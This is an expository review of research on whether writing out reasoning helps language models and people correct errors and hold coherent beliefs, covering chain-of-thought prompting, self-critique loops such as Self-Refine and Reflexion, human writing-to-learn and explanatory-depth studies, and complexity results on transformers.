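# Does writing out reasoning help language models correct themselves and hold coherent beliefs?

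## What writing out reasoning means, and how to tell whether it helped

Externalized reasoning is reasoning that a person or machine writes out, either before or after giving an answer. People have long used writing this way. For example, a student works through a proof on paper, or a lawyer drafts an argument and finds a step missing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do something that looks similar. They write out long reasoning before they answer, and a user can tell them to criticise and revise what they wrote. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the answers more accurate or the stated views more consistent, partly because they measure quite different things and call them all self-correction.

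### How written text becomes input

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model uses its context, all the text currently available to it, to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process. When the model starts the tenth sentence of an answer, its input includes the previous nine and the user's question. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, don't change while the model produces the answer.

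In a September 2026 article on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a model that has to find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It tries 5 and 5, checks the product, and gets 25. With that failed attempt still in its context, it then tries 3 and 7. A model ordinarily can only add to what it has written, not erase it, so a mistake it doesn't catch also becomes input to everything that follows.

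In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) built a method on this property. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation before each token, however hard the problem. They therefore trained models to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, and then the answer, 86. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while models with one improved with size. But with only 374 human-written Python tasks to train on, a model that traced each program line by line predicted 5% of the outputs correctly, against 10% for a model that predicted them directly. More generally, according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a scratchpad keeps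 earlier results available to later steps but does not check that one step follows from another.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model generates before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to produce one without extra training by putting eight solved problems, each with its working, into the prompt. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he has 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When they included the working, it wrote out the two steps and reached the correct answer, 9. Chains of thought improved results only in models with around 100 billion weights. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when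 they answered directly.

Two of Wei and colleagues' control tests help explain why the method worked. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both scored about the same as no reasoning at all, so extra tokens alone did not help, and the reasoning had to come first, at least on grade-school maths with the models of 2022. This is some evidence that the written reasoning contributed to the answer, but it doesn't show how closely any particular chain reflects the computation that produced the answer, a property called faithfulness. When they read 50 chains that ended in a right answer, they found two that had reached it by coincidence.

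Most leading systems today are reasoning models: language models that their developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning the model makes attempts, something scores them, and the training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published one recipe in detail. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded each one for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the proper markers, and ignored what the reasoning contained. The training then compared each attempt with its group:

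advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then, ignoring the formatting reward, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training favours the whole text of the right attempts, including any detours. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages where the model went back over its work. DeepSeek-AI had not taught it to do that, but the training relied on a checker that had the right answers. A reasoning model may therefore re-examine its work without outside help when it answers, even though it learned the habit over thousands of training steps in which an external checker marked its answers.

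According to OpenAI's current guide for developers, such reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. These tokens take up room in the context, though developers cannot see them. When a model answers a follow-up question, it can have access to its previous answer but not to the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 by default start each new turn of a conversation without the reasoning from earlier turns, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Preserved thinking* says that saved reasoning can be used only in the conversation that produced it and only by models able to read it. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, cannot use the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1.

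Models can also do extra computation without writing it out. Some designs run each token through the same layers more than once, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly does this, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. Raschka still classifies Astra as a reasoning model, and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, these models still need written tokens to carry out a long calculation.

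### The self-critique loop

In a self-critique loop, a model gives an answer, criticises it in writing and revises it, once or repeatedly. Two papers from March 2023 introduced the original forms of the loop, which differ in what they feed back to the model.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model and three prompts. In one example, a program has to add up the numbers from 1 to N. The first prompt yields a draft that adds them one by one. The second prompt gives the model the task and the draft, and asks for criticism that names a specific fault and suggests a remedy. The model writes that the code is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. The third prompt supplies the task, the draft and the criticism, and the model writes a new version that uses the formula. The criticism and revision steps then repeat, for at most four rounds. In later rounds,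 the revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and critiques so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

Apart from the worked examples in the prompts, everything in that loop comes from the model. This is called intrinsic self-correction, because the model revises its answer without any new information, tool result or verdict from outside. It requires both error detection, which is noticing that an answer is wrong, and error correction, which is replacing it with a right one. A model can fail at one but not the other. On maths problems, Self-Refine gained at most 0.2 percentage points without outside help but more than 5 when an outside source flagged the wrong answers, which suggests that the models could fix some errors they had not been able to find.

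In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) fed a lesson from a failed attempt back into the next one. Their system has an actor, which attempts the task, an evaluator, which scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model, which reads the attempt and the score and writes a note about what went wrong. In AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, an agent would often act as though it were holding an object it had never picked up, and continue for many moves. After the failure, the system writes the note, resets the game and adds the note to the context for the next attempt. It usually keeps one to three notes in memory. The weights do not change, so the lesson has an effect only while the note is in the context.

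In Reflexion, the source of the verdict varied by task. For HotPotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, a program compared the agent's answer with the correct one. That is an external check, meaning a signal of error from outside the model's own text, such as a test, a proof checker, a separate verifier or a person. In one version of the AlfWorld experiment, a language model judged the attempt, which is much closer to self-review. Programming was a mixed case, because the computer ran the code but the model wrote the tests. A good result for Reflexion can therefore support either self-review or external checks, depending on the task.

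### Three questions about a revision

Researchers who ask whether written reasoning "helps" may be asking whether it makes a model's answers more accurate, makes them more consistent with one another, or leads the model to update its beliefs to fit the evidence. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It then reviews all its answers, corrects 6 wrong ones, and changes 5 right ones to wrong ones. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 71%.

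| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 65 | 5 |
| Wrong at first | 6 | 24 |

The score goes from 70 to 71 because six answers changed from wrong to right and five changed from right to wrong. That split is about what chance would produce. Some of the eleven answers might have changed anyway, because a model can answer differently when asked the same question again.

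The two rates also tell us something the total does not. The review fixed 6 of 30 wrong answers (20%) and broke 5 of 70 right ones (about 7%). If *a* is the share of answers right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers fixed and *b* the share of right answers broken, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *b*

With the same two rates, a model that starts at 90% accuracy loses about four points, because it has many more right answers to spoil than errors to fix. Review at these rates raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 74%.

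An experiment's design can also prevent right answers from becoming wrong. In the HotPotQA runs, the Reflexion agents retried only the questions they had failed. A user who does not know which answers are wrong cannot limit retries this way, so a retry could replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Published results are seldom as tidy as the example. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) ran a small model on 100 questions under two kinds of reflection, one in free text and one that forced each diagnosis into a fixed format. Accuracy was 50% with free text and 38% with the fixed format. Only one of the two methods was right on 34 of the questions, free text on 23 and the fixed format on 11. These counts compare two methods rather than a first answer with its revision, and Zhou chose the questions partly by how free-text reflection had done on them. They still show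 that two methods can differ on many more questions than the gap in their accuracy suggests.

The other two questions concern a model's expressed beliefs, meaning what its answers state or imply, with no claim about an inner mental state. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) measure these beliefs by having a separate judge model read the text and rate from 0 to 1 how strongly it supports a proposition.

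Coherence is agreement among a set of answers under logic, probability or a stable preference order. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance is incoherent, and so is someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Psychologists have also tested people with a logical example, which applies equally to models. Someone affirms that whales are mammals and that mammals have hair, but denies that whales have hair. These answers can't all be true. Whales do have a little hair, so affirming that they do would make all three answers true. But denying that whales are mammals would also restore coherence, and would leave only one true answer instead of two. Logic requires at least one answer to change but doesn't determine which, so greater coherence doesn't prove greater accuracy.

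Whether beliefs follow evidence is a question about how they change. He and colleagues start from a property of ideal Bayesian reasoning, the kind that updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory: nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update from the starting belief alone. They take the belief expressed at the beginning of a model's output and the belief at the end, and fit a line across many questions:

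change in belief = slope × starting belief + constant + error

The slope should be zero. If a model moves from 0.7 to 0.85 after reasoning about one forecast, and from 0.3 to 0.15 on another, its slope is 0.75. A consistently positive slope indicates belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency for reasoning to push a belief further in the direction it already leaned. No single case can establish entrenchment, since the evidence may really have favoured the starting view, so the measure needs many questions. Accuracy doesn't show whether a model used the evidence properly either, because a model can be right by having memorised the answer in training, without using the evidence in front of it, and a reasoner who weighs misleading evidence properly can still be wrong.

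One view is that writing out reasoning lets a model get further with a problem and catch mistakes. A second is that a model reviewing its own text mostly repeats or defends its first answer, because whatever caused the error also affects the review. A third is that reliable correction requires an external check, and that written criticism is mainly useful for working out what to do after the check finds a fault.

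## What writing does to people's errors and beliefs

The idea that writing exposes mistakes comes from human experience, and psychologists and education researchers have studied parts of it for decades. Most experiments measure how much people learn, or how well they think they understand something. Very few count the contradictions in a person's beliefs, though contradictions are usually what writers mean when they say that writing out an argument showed them it was flawed.

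### Writing to learn

The largest body of evidence comes from schools. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments in which pupils from the first year of primary school to the last year of high school wrote about what they were studying. On average, writing raised test results by 0.30 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil who wrote did better than about 62% of the comparison group. Extra lessons can't explain the gain, because the analysis left out experiments in which the two groups had different amounts of teaching or covered different material. The effect was about the same size in all three subjects and at all ages.

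The better-controlled experiments found smaller effects. *Learning through Writing* (2023), a summary of the same data by Clearing House Unterricht at the Technical University of Munich, reports an average effect of 0.21 in the 31 experiments that randomly assigned pupils or classes and 0.42 in the 25 that did not. In the nine experiments that lost more than a tenth of their pupils, the average was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. So writing probably helps pupils learn, but a teacher might not notice the effect in a single class.

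Part of that benefit may come from what the pupils had to write about. Some teachers used metacognitive prompts, which ask pupils to think about their own understanding, for example by writing down what still confuses them. Experiments with such prompts had an average effect of 0.40, against 0.15 for those without. *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (Bangert-Drowns and colleagues, 2004), an earlier meta-analysis of 48 school programmes, found a small benefit overall. The benefit was larger where teachers used metacognitive prompts or kept the programme going for longer, and smaller where the writing assignments were long. Graham and colleagues concluded that no feature of the writing activity reliably changed the effect, so the gap between 0.40 and 0.15 could reflect other differences between the experiments. If the prompts did cause the gap,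 much of the gain comes from an instruction to check one's own understanding, and producing text alone does little. The criticism step of a self-critique loop gives a model a similar instruction.

These experiments used ordinary school tests. A higher score can mean either that a pupil corrected a false belief or that the pupil learned something on which they had no previous belief.

### How writing could change what a writer thinks

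Writers often report that they didn't know what they thought until they wrote it down. The two main theories of how that happens differ on which part of writing is responsible.

The education researchers Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia set out the older theory in 1987. They described inexperienced writing as knowledge-telling, in which writers remember an idea, put it into words and move on to the next. Experts do knowledge-transforming. They have a goal for the text, such as persuading a sceptical reader that a tax is fair, and have to fit the content to that goal. This may force them to work out what would make any tax fair, which is a question about the subject rather than the text. On this theory, the same deliberate planning produces both a better text and a better understanding.

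Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, object that this account treats ideas as finished items waiting in memory. Their dual-process theory borrows from artificial neural networks, in which knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Their example is a small network that other researchers trained on facts about plants and animals. Given "canary" and "can", it produces "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing", although no unit stores any of those facts. In the same way, they argue, a writer constructs an idea while writing the sentence. The sentence captures only part of what the writer knows. It then feeds back into the writer's memory and dampens the part just expressed, so the next sentence draws on what is left. This can lead writers to thoughts they have never had before. A language model's text also feeds back into the model, but only as added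 input.

Galbraith and Baaijen treat deliberate planning as a second process that reorganises the writer's existing ideas and makes the text clearer, but adds no new ideas.

The theories make different predictions about which writers learn most. Baaijen and Galbraith (2018) tested these predictions in *Discovery Through Writing* with 84 students at the University of Groningen, 78 of whom were included in the analysis. Each student spent ten minutes listing ideas about whether growing dependence on computers and the internet is a good thing. Half then spent five minutes on a structured outline, and the other half wrote one sentence summing up their opinion. Everyone then had 30 minutes to write an article for the university newspaper, while software recorded every keystroke. Before and after writing, the students rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they knew about the topic. Two judges scored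 the articles.

Earlier research had mostly relied on people thinking aloud as they wrote. Baaijen and Galbraith avoided this because talking can disrupt writing or make it more deliberate than usual. Any added deliberation would tend to make the planning theory look right. They instead used keystrokes to measure how much students rearranged the text as a whole and how spontaneously they wrote sentences. Some students paused for a long time and then typed a clean sentence, while others started quickly and revised as they went.

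Students who rearranged their text more reported larger gains in understanding, as both theories predict. Students who wrote more sentences spontaneously also reported larger gains, but only if they had started from a one-sentence opinion. Those who wrote spontaneously after starting from an outline tended to report that they understood less afterwards. Overall, students who wrote better articles did not report larger gains. This is a problem for the knowledge-transforming account, according to which good writing and new understanding have the same cause.

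The result favours the dual-process theory, with some reservations. Baaijen and Galbraith assigned the type of plan at random, but the students chose how to write, so something else about the spontaneous writers could explain their gains. The measure of understanding is a bigger problem, because a student who became convinced of something false while writing, and felt well informed afterwards, would count as having gained understanding.

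### Explaining and the feeling of understanding

In another line of research, psychologists treat a fall in the same kind of rating as an improvement. The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, but they fell less for facts such as the names of capital cities, for the plots of films and for procedures such as cooking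 pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't account for the whole effect.

The basic result has held up. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. (In a preregistered study, the researchers publish their plan before they collect the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis later.)

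The usual explanation of the fall in ratings is that when people try to write down how a zipper works, they reach a particular step they can't fill in. If so, the experiment is a clean demonstration of writing exposing a gap in knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses a competing explanation. Somebody who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works generally wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. People may therefore give themselves a high first rating because they know how to use the object. Being asked for a mechanism would then change how they interpret the question, without showing them any gap in their knowledge.

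In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious problem. They asked people to rate their understanding of six things, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. In their second experiment, with six mechanical devices, a comparison group typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. The third experiment repeated this with two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic topics (trade with China and legal immigration).

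| Rating of understanding, from 1 to 7 | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: the device they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment: the five devices they did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Second experiment: all six, after copying a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Third experiment: the topic they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Third experiment: the five topics they did not explain | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
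| Third experiment: all six, after copying a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

After people tried to explain how a zipper works, they also thought they knew less about how snow forms. In the second experiment, about half of the fall in ratings also appeared in people who had only copied out a paragraph, so some of it seems to come from giving a second rating at all. Ratings fell further in the groups that explained, but this extra fall looks like a general loss of confidence, because writing about zippers wouldn't reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of snow.

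People probably still notice some particular gaps while they write an explanation, but a drop in their self-ratings isn't evidence of this, because the ratings drop just as much for things they haven't written about. To show that writing exposes gaps, an experimenter would have to ask people which steps they could not explain and check whether those were the steps they had got wrong.

### Whether explaining changes opinions

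If writing an explanation makes people less sure of themselves, it might also soften strong opinions. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, reported that it does. They asked 198 Americans about policies such as a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants gave their position from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), which the researchers turned into a measure of extremity:

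extremity = |position − 4|

The extremity score runs from 0 for someone in the middle to 3 for someone at either end. Participants then explained, step by step, how a policy would work. Average understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45. Among those who stated their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. People might have toned down their second answer because they were embarrassed by a poor explanation, so Fernbach and colleagues had another group state their position only once, after explaining. That group averaged 1.19, also lower than the first group's 1.41 before explaining.

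In a second experiment, with 112 people in the analysis, Fernbach and colleagues compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for supporting or opposing it. People's positions became less extreme after they explained the policy, but listing reasons did not change how extreme they were. The researchers argued that a reason can rest on a value or on something the person once heard, so people can list several without finding out how little they know. In a third experiment, people could give a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the issue. Among those with the strongest views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

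This finding hasn't replicated. If it had, it would have been useful to anyone designing a prompt for a person or a model, because it implies that the kind of writing matters more than the amount. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran two preregistered replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the third, with 343. People again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions did not become more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio did reproduce an older finding that people who justify a belief they already hold come to hold it more strongly. In *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) found that, among 5,139 citizens of Hong Kong, positions were more extreme after people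 had set out their understanding of a policy.

The original comparison between explanations and reasons used groups of 47 and 65 people, and the difference in extremity was barely statistically significant. The replications were several times larger. Hong Kong after its recent political conflict is an unusual setting, and Walker and colleagues chose more controversial policies, so their reversal may not apply elsewhere. But the claim that explaining moderates opinions now has little support. The evidence still shows that people can admit they understand a policy less well than they thought without changing their opinion of it.

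Even if the original result had held, it would have been weak evidence about accuracy or coherence. A moderate position on carbon trading can be wrong, and it can conflict with a person's other views as easily as an extreme one.

### Arguing for a position and justifying an answer

The policy studies didn't check whether people's lower self-ratings were any more accurate than their first ones. Fisher and Keil came closer to checking this for arguments in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*. They asked people to rate how well they could justify their position on 20 controversial topics, including the death penalty and the existence of God, and then had them write the best argument they could on four of these. Among the 95 people analyzed, the average rating on a seven-point scale fell from 4.40 before writing to 3.72 after.

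Fisher and Keil then asked independent judges to rate 36 of the written arguments. The judges' average rating was 3.31, while the writers had rated the same arguments 4.03 after writing them. So writing corrected some of the writers' overconfidence, but much of it remained. The people who cared most about the topic remained the most overconfident. They rated their own arguments more highly than other writers rated theirs, both before and after writing, but the judges did not find their arguments any better.

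In a later experiment, participants wrote an argument for the opposing side before rating their ability to defend their own. How strongly they felt about the issue then no longer predicted how well they expected to do, so writing out the other side seems to reduce one source of bias in how people judge their arguments. But participants were still overconfident, since their ratings fell from 4.20 to 3.47 after they wrote arguments for their own side.

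These are all judgements about oneself, but Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, measured right and wrong answers. They gave 3,667 people in Britain five short problems, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants without special instructions got an average of 2.24 right. Those who had to explain each answer in at least one written sentence got about 2.5, a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, and took roughly four times as long.

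Other groups in the experiment did better than the people who wrote explanations. One group worked through three practice problems, learned the right answers and was told to think carefully. They then got about 2.7 of the five test problems right without writing anything. Another group also read explanations of the mistakes and wrote a summary of what they had learned, and got about 3.2 right. Because this group both wrote and received feedback, its score doesn't show how much the writing contributed. Still, telling people the right answers to a few similar problems helped at least as much as having them explain their reasoning on every problem.

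Isler and Yilmaz also ran a version that comes close to intrinsic self-correction. People first answered each problem under a five-second limit, which most of them overran. They then saw their answer again and had at least ten seconds to confirm or change it. Half of them also had to explain their reasoning in writing. The average rose from about 1.7 to 2.2 correct answers in the group that wrote and from about 1.6 to 2.1 in the group that didn't, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. People who answered only once, without a time limit, averaged 2.24. Revising therefore made up for the effect of hurrying but did not improve on a single unhurried answer, with or without written reasoning.

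The experiment hints that written reasoning helps people before they commit to an answer but not afterwards. However, the group that wrote while revising had also started under time pressure, and the benefit of writing explanations was small enough that it could easily go undetected in a group of 200.

### Contradictions between beliefs

The experiments so far concern single answers or confidence in them. The nearest studies of whether written or spoken justification makes a person's answers agree with one another concern framing effects. In the best-known case, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between a treatment with a certain outcome and a gamble. Many take the certain option when it reads "200 people will be saved" and avoid it when it reads "400 people will die", although the outcome is the same. Preferring an option under one description and rejecting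 it under another is incoherent. Isler and Yilmaz cite several older experiments in which asking people to justify their choice reduced this effect. This is encouraging, but framing experiments usually show each wording to a different group. Experiments designed this way can show that a population's choices became more consistent, but not that any one person noticed a conflict and resolved it.

In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo looked for contradictions within each person's beliefs. They started from the idea that nobody can check all their beliefs against each other. Someone with only 100 beliefs would have 4,950 pairs to compare, and comparing pairs would still miss some contradictions. In the example of whales and hair, any two of the three answers are compatible, but all three together are not, and 100 beliefs make 161,700 sets of three. So they expected people to notice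 contradictions only among beliefs that happen to be in mind at the same time.

In their first study, 500 Americans each answered one of four sets of three multiple-choice questions. One set asked in which month the US presidential vote is certified, on what date in 2021 rioters stormed the Capitol, and what official event was taking place there at the time. Some people started with the question that is easiest to get wrong, before anything had reminded them of the relevant facts. Others answered the same questions in the reverse order. In the first group, 20.5% gave contradictory answers, compared with 8% in the second. The researchers never counted "I don't know" as a contradiction, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

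Participants then saw all three questions together with their answers and could say which answers they wanted to change. In the group that had seen the hard question first, 23% wanted to change something, compared with 10.7% in the other group. People with contradictory answers were much more likely to want a change than people whose answers were consistent. About 70% of those who made a change picked an answer that was contributing to a contradiction.

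People can also seem to contradict themselves because they have changed their reading of a question. Somebody who says that all ducks lay eggs, and then that male ducks don't, was probably thinking of species the first time. The second study, with 274 people, was designed to separate such cases from real contradictions. Each person answered one set like the whale questions and one like the duck questions. On the whale-type questions, 21.9% gave contradictory answers, and when these people changed an answer, 97% of the time it was one involved in the contradiction. When asked to explain their answers, 42% of those who had contradicted themselves attributed the result to the answers themselves, compared with 8% for the duck-type questions. The rest mostly attributed it to their reading of the question. By Sommer and Lombrozo's strictest count, 8% of participants contradicted themselves, chose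 to change an answer and accepted that it had been wrong.

This is good evidence that people hold contradictory beliefs about ordinary subjects, and that the order in which facts come to mind affects how often the contradictions show. It is weaker evidence about how people correct them. Every participant saw their answers side by side, so we can't tell how many would have changed an answer if simply asked again. Participants also only had to say which answer they would change, not what they would change it to. Even in the easier order, only 39% of people gave answers that were both consistent and correct.

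Nobody in these studies had to write anything before deciding whether to revise. The results do suggest that writing could help because sentences stay on the page, so a belief stated in the first paragraph is still visible when a conflicting one appears in the fifth. But someone arguing for a position may write down only the beliefs that support it and leave out the one that conflicts with it.

None of the experiments described here directly tests whether writing makes a person's beliefs more consistent. To test this, researchers could find people whose answers to a set of questions contradict each other, then have some write about the topic, show others their answers side by side, and do neither with the rest. They would then need to ask everyone the same questions again and count the remaining contradictions and the true answers in each group.

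## The view that writing lets a model go further and catch its mistakes

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can do only a fixed amount of computation per token. Writing out its reasoning gives it more computation before it answers, which a person can get by thinking for longer without writing anything. This is the best-supported part of the case for writing out reasoning. The evidence that models also catch their own mistakes as they write is newer and more mixed.

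### Why written steps help

Suppose a ball is under the left one of three identical cups, and someone makes four swaps: left with middle, middle with right, left with middle, left with right. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap produces "middle, right, right, left". Each step requires only the previous position and the current swap, so the work per step stays the same however many swaps there are.

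A model that answers at once has to handle every swap inside its layers. It can combine swaps in pairs, so it doesn't need a layer for each one. The first two swaps together move whatever was on the left to the right, and the last two move whatever was on the right to the left, so the ball ends up on the left. Each round of pairing halves the number of moves that remain. Four swaps take two rounds and 1,000 take ten, which might fit into a model's layers. But the number of rounds keeps growing with the number of swaps, so a long enough sequence won't fit into a fixed number of layers.

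With two cups there is a shortcut, since only whether the number of swaps is odd or even matters, but with five or more objects there probably isn't one. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), tracking five or more objects is complete for a class of problems called NC¹, which means that any other problem in the class can be converted into it. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, proved the same for following identical objects in a video. A transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps without writing something down, though the proof doesn't cover three cups.

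Liu and Lee also made 100 short videos in which three identical cups or cards go through five swaps. Every existing model they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, found the right object about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Some of these models listed the swaps, but their lists didn't match the video, and one wrong step made everything after it wrong. Liu and Lee then trained an open model, Molmo2, to write out the objects' paths before answering, and its accuracy rose above 90%. Training on the answers alone had failed. So written steps did carry intermediate results forward, but this helped only when those results were right.

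### How many steps a problem needs

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for problems that look more like schoolwork. One problem was to evaluate expressions such as (2 + 3) × (7 − 4), using arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number so that every number fits into one token. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer of fixed depth can't answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression. But a transformer with five layers, whose width doesn't depend on that length, can solve them all by writing out the steps, which in this example are 5 × (7 − 4), then 5 × 3, then 15. For systems of linear equations, four layers are enough.

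This works because every token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the number of operations a model can perform one after another can't exceed its depth without written steps, but can reach T with T written steps.

Feng and colleagues extended the result to dynamic programming, a method that splits a large problem into smaller ones, solves them in order and stores each answer for reuse. They also trained small transformers on four tasks, with a million examples per dataset. Three-layer models that wrote out their steps were almost perfect on all four tasks, while models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with five layers. To solve five equations in five unknowns, a model had to write about 500 tokens without an error.

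In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how the number of steps it writes grows with the length of the input, *n*.

| Written steps | Roughly, for an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic in *n* | 10 | Slightly more at most; no concrete problem is known where this helps |
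| Proportional to *n* | 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking swaps |
| Proportional to *n*² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Any fixed power of 1,000 | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In theory, therefore, a few words of written reasoning add almost nothing, while reasoning about as long as the problem itself adds a lot. The lower rows are less practical, because a million steps is far more than the tens of thousands of tokens that OpenAI's guide gives as the upper range for its models' reasoning.

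In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that allowing enough extra steps always makes more problems solvable. For any reasonable number of steps *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, and any ε > 0, some yes-or-no problems are solvable with about *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) steps but not with about *r*(*n*). For example, *n*^2.01 steps can solve something that *n*² steps can't. Earlier results had only shown a difference between *t* steps and *t*⁹. Le and colleagues added meaningless symbols to the end of the input, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. This let them show that if *r*(*n*) and *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) steps solved the same problems, then so would *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) and *r*(*n*)^(1+2ε), and so on until the gap was wide enough to contradict the earlier results. This theorem, unlike the one about arithmetic, doesn't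 depend on an unproved conjecture.

All of these results are about what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights. They don't show that training will find that setting. Feng and colleagues did train small models, but on correct worked solutions. The results also don't involve noticing mistakes, because the transformers in the proofs never make any.

### Facts that don't combine until one is on the page

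A model that doesn't write out its reasoning can fail at questions that take only two steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall each fact separately. They usually got such questions right when they could write "the person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing", but did no better than chance when they had to name the city immediately.

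One possible reason is that the model has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace, and may have stored the facts in the wrong order. Balesni and colleagues trained different layers on each kind of fact to force the right order, but the model still failed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch. Its lower layers worked out the linking entity, here Hay. But in training, the second fact had appeared only as a question on its own, which the lower layers answered, so the upper layers had learned only to pass that answer to the output. The model could combine two facts only if its training included examples that used the second one as a second step.

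Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by running the model's internal state through the same layers twice. Writing "Hay" probably has much the same effect, because the name goes back in through the early layers, where the model can look up a birthplace.

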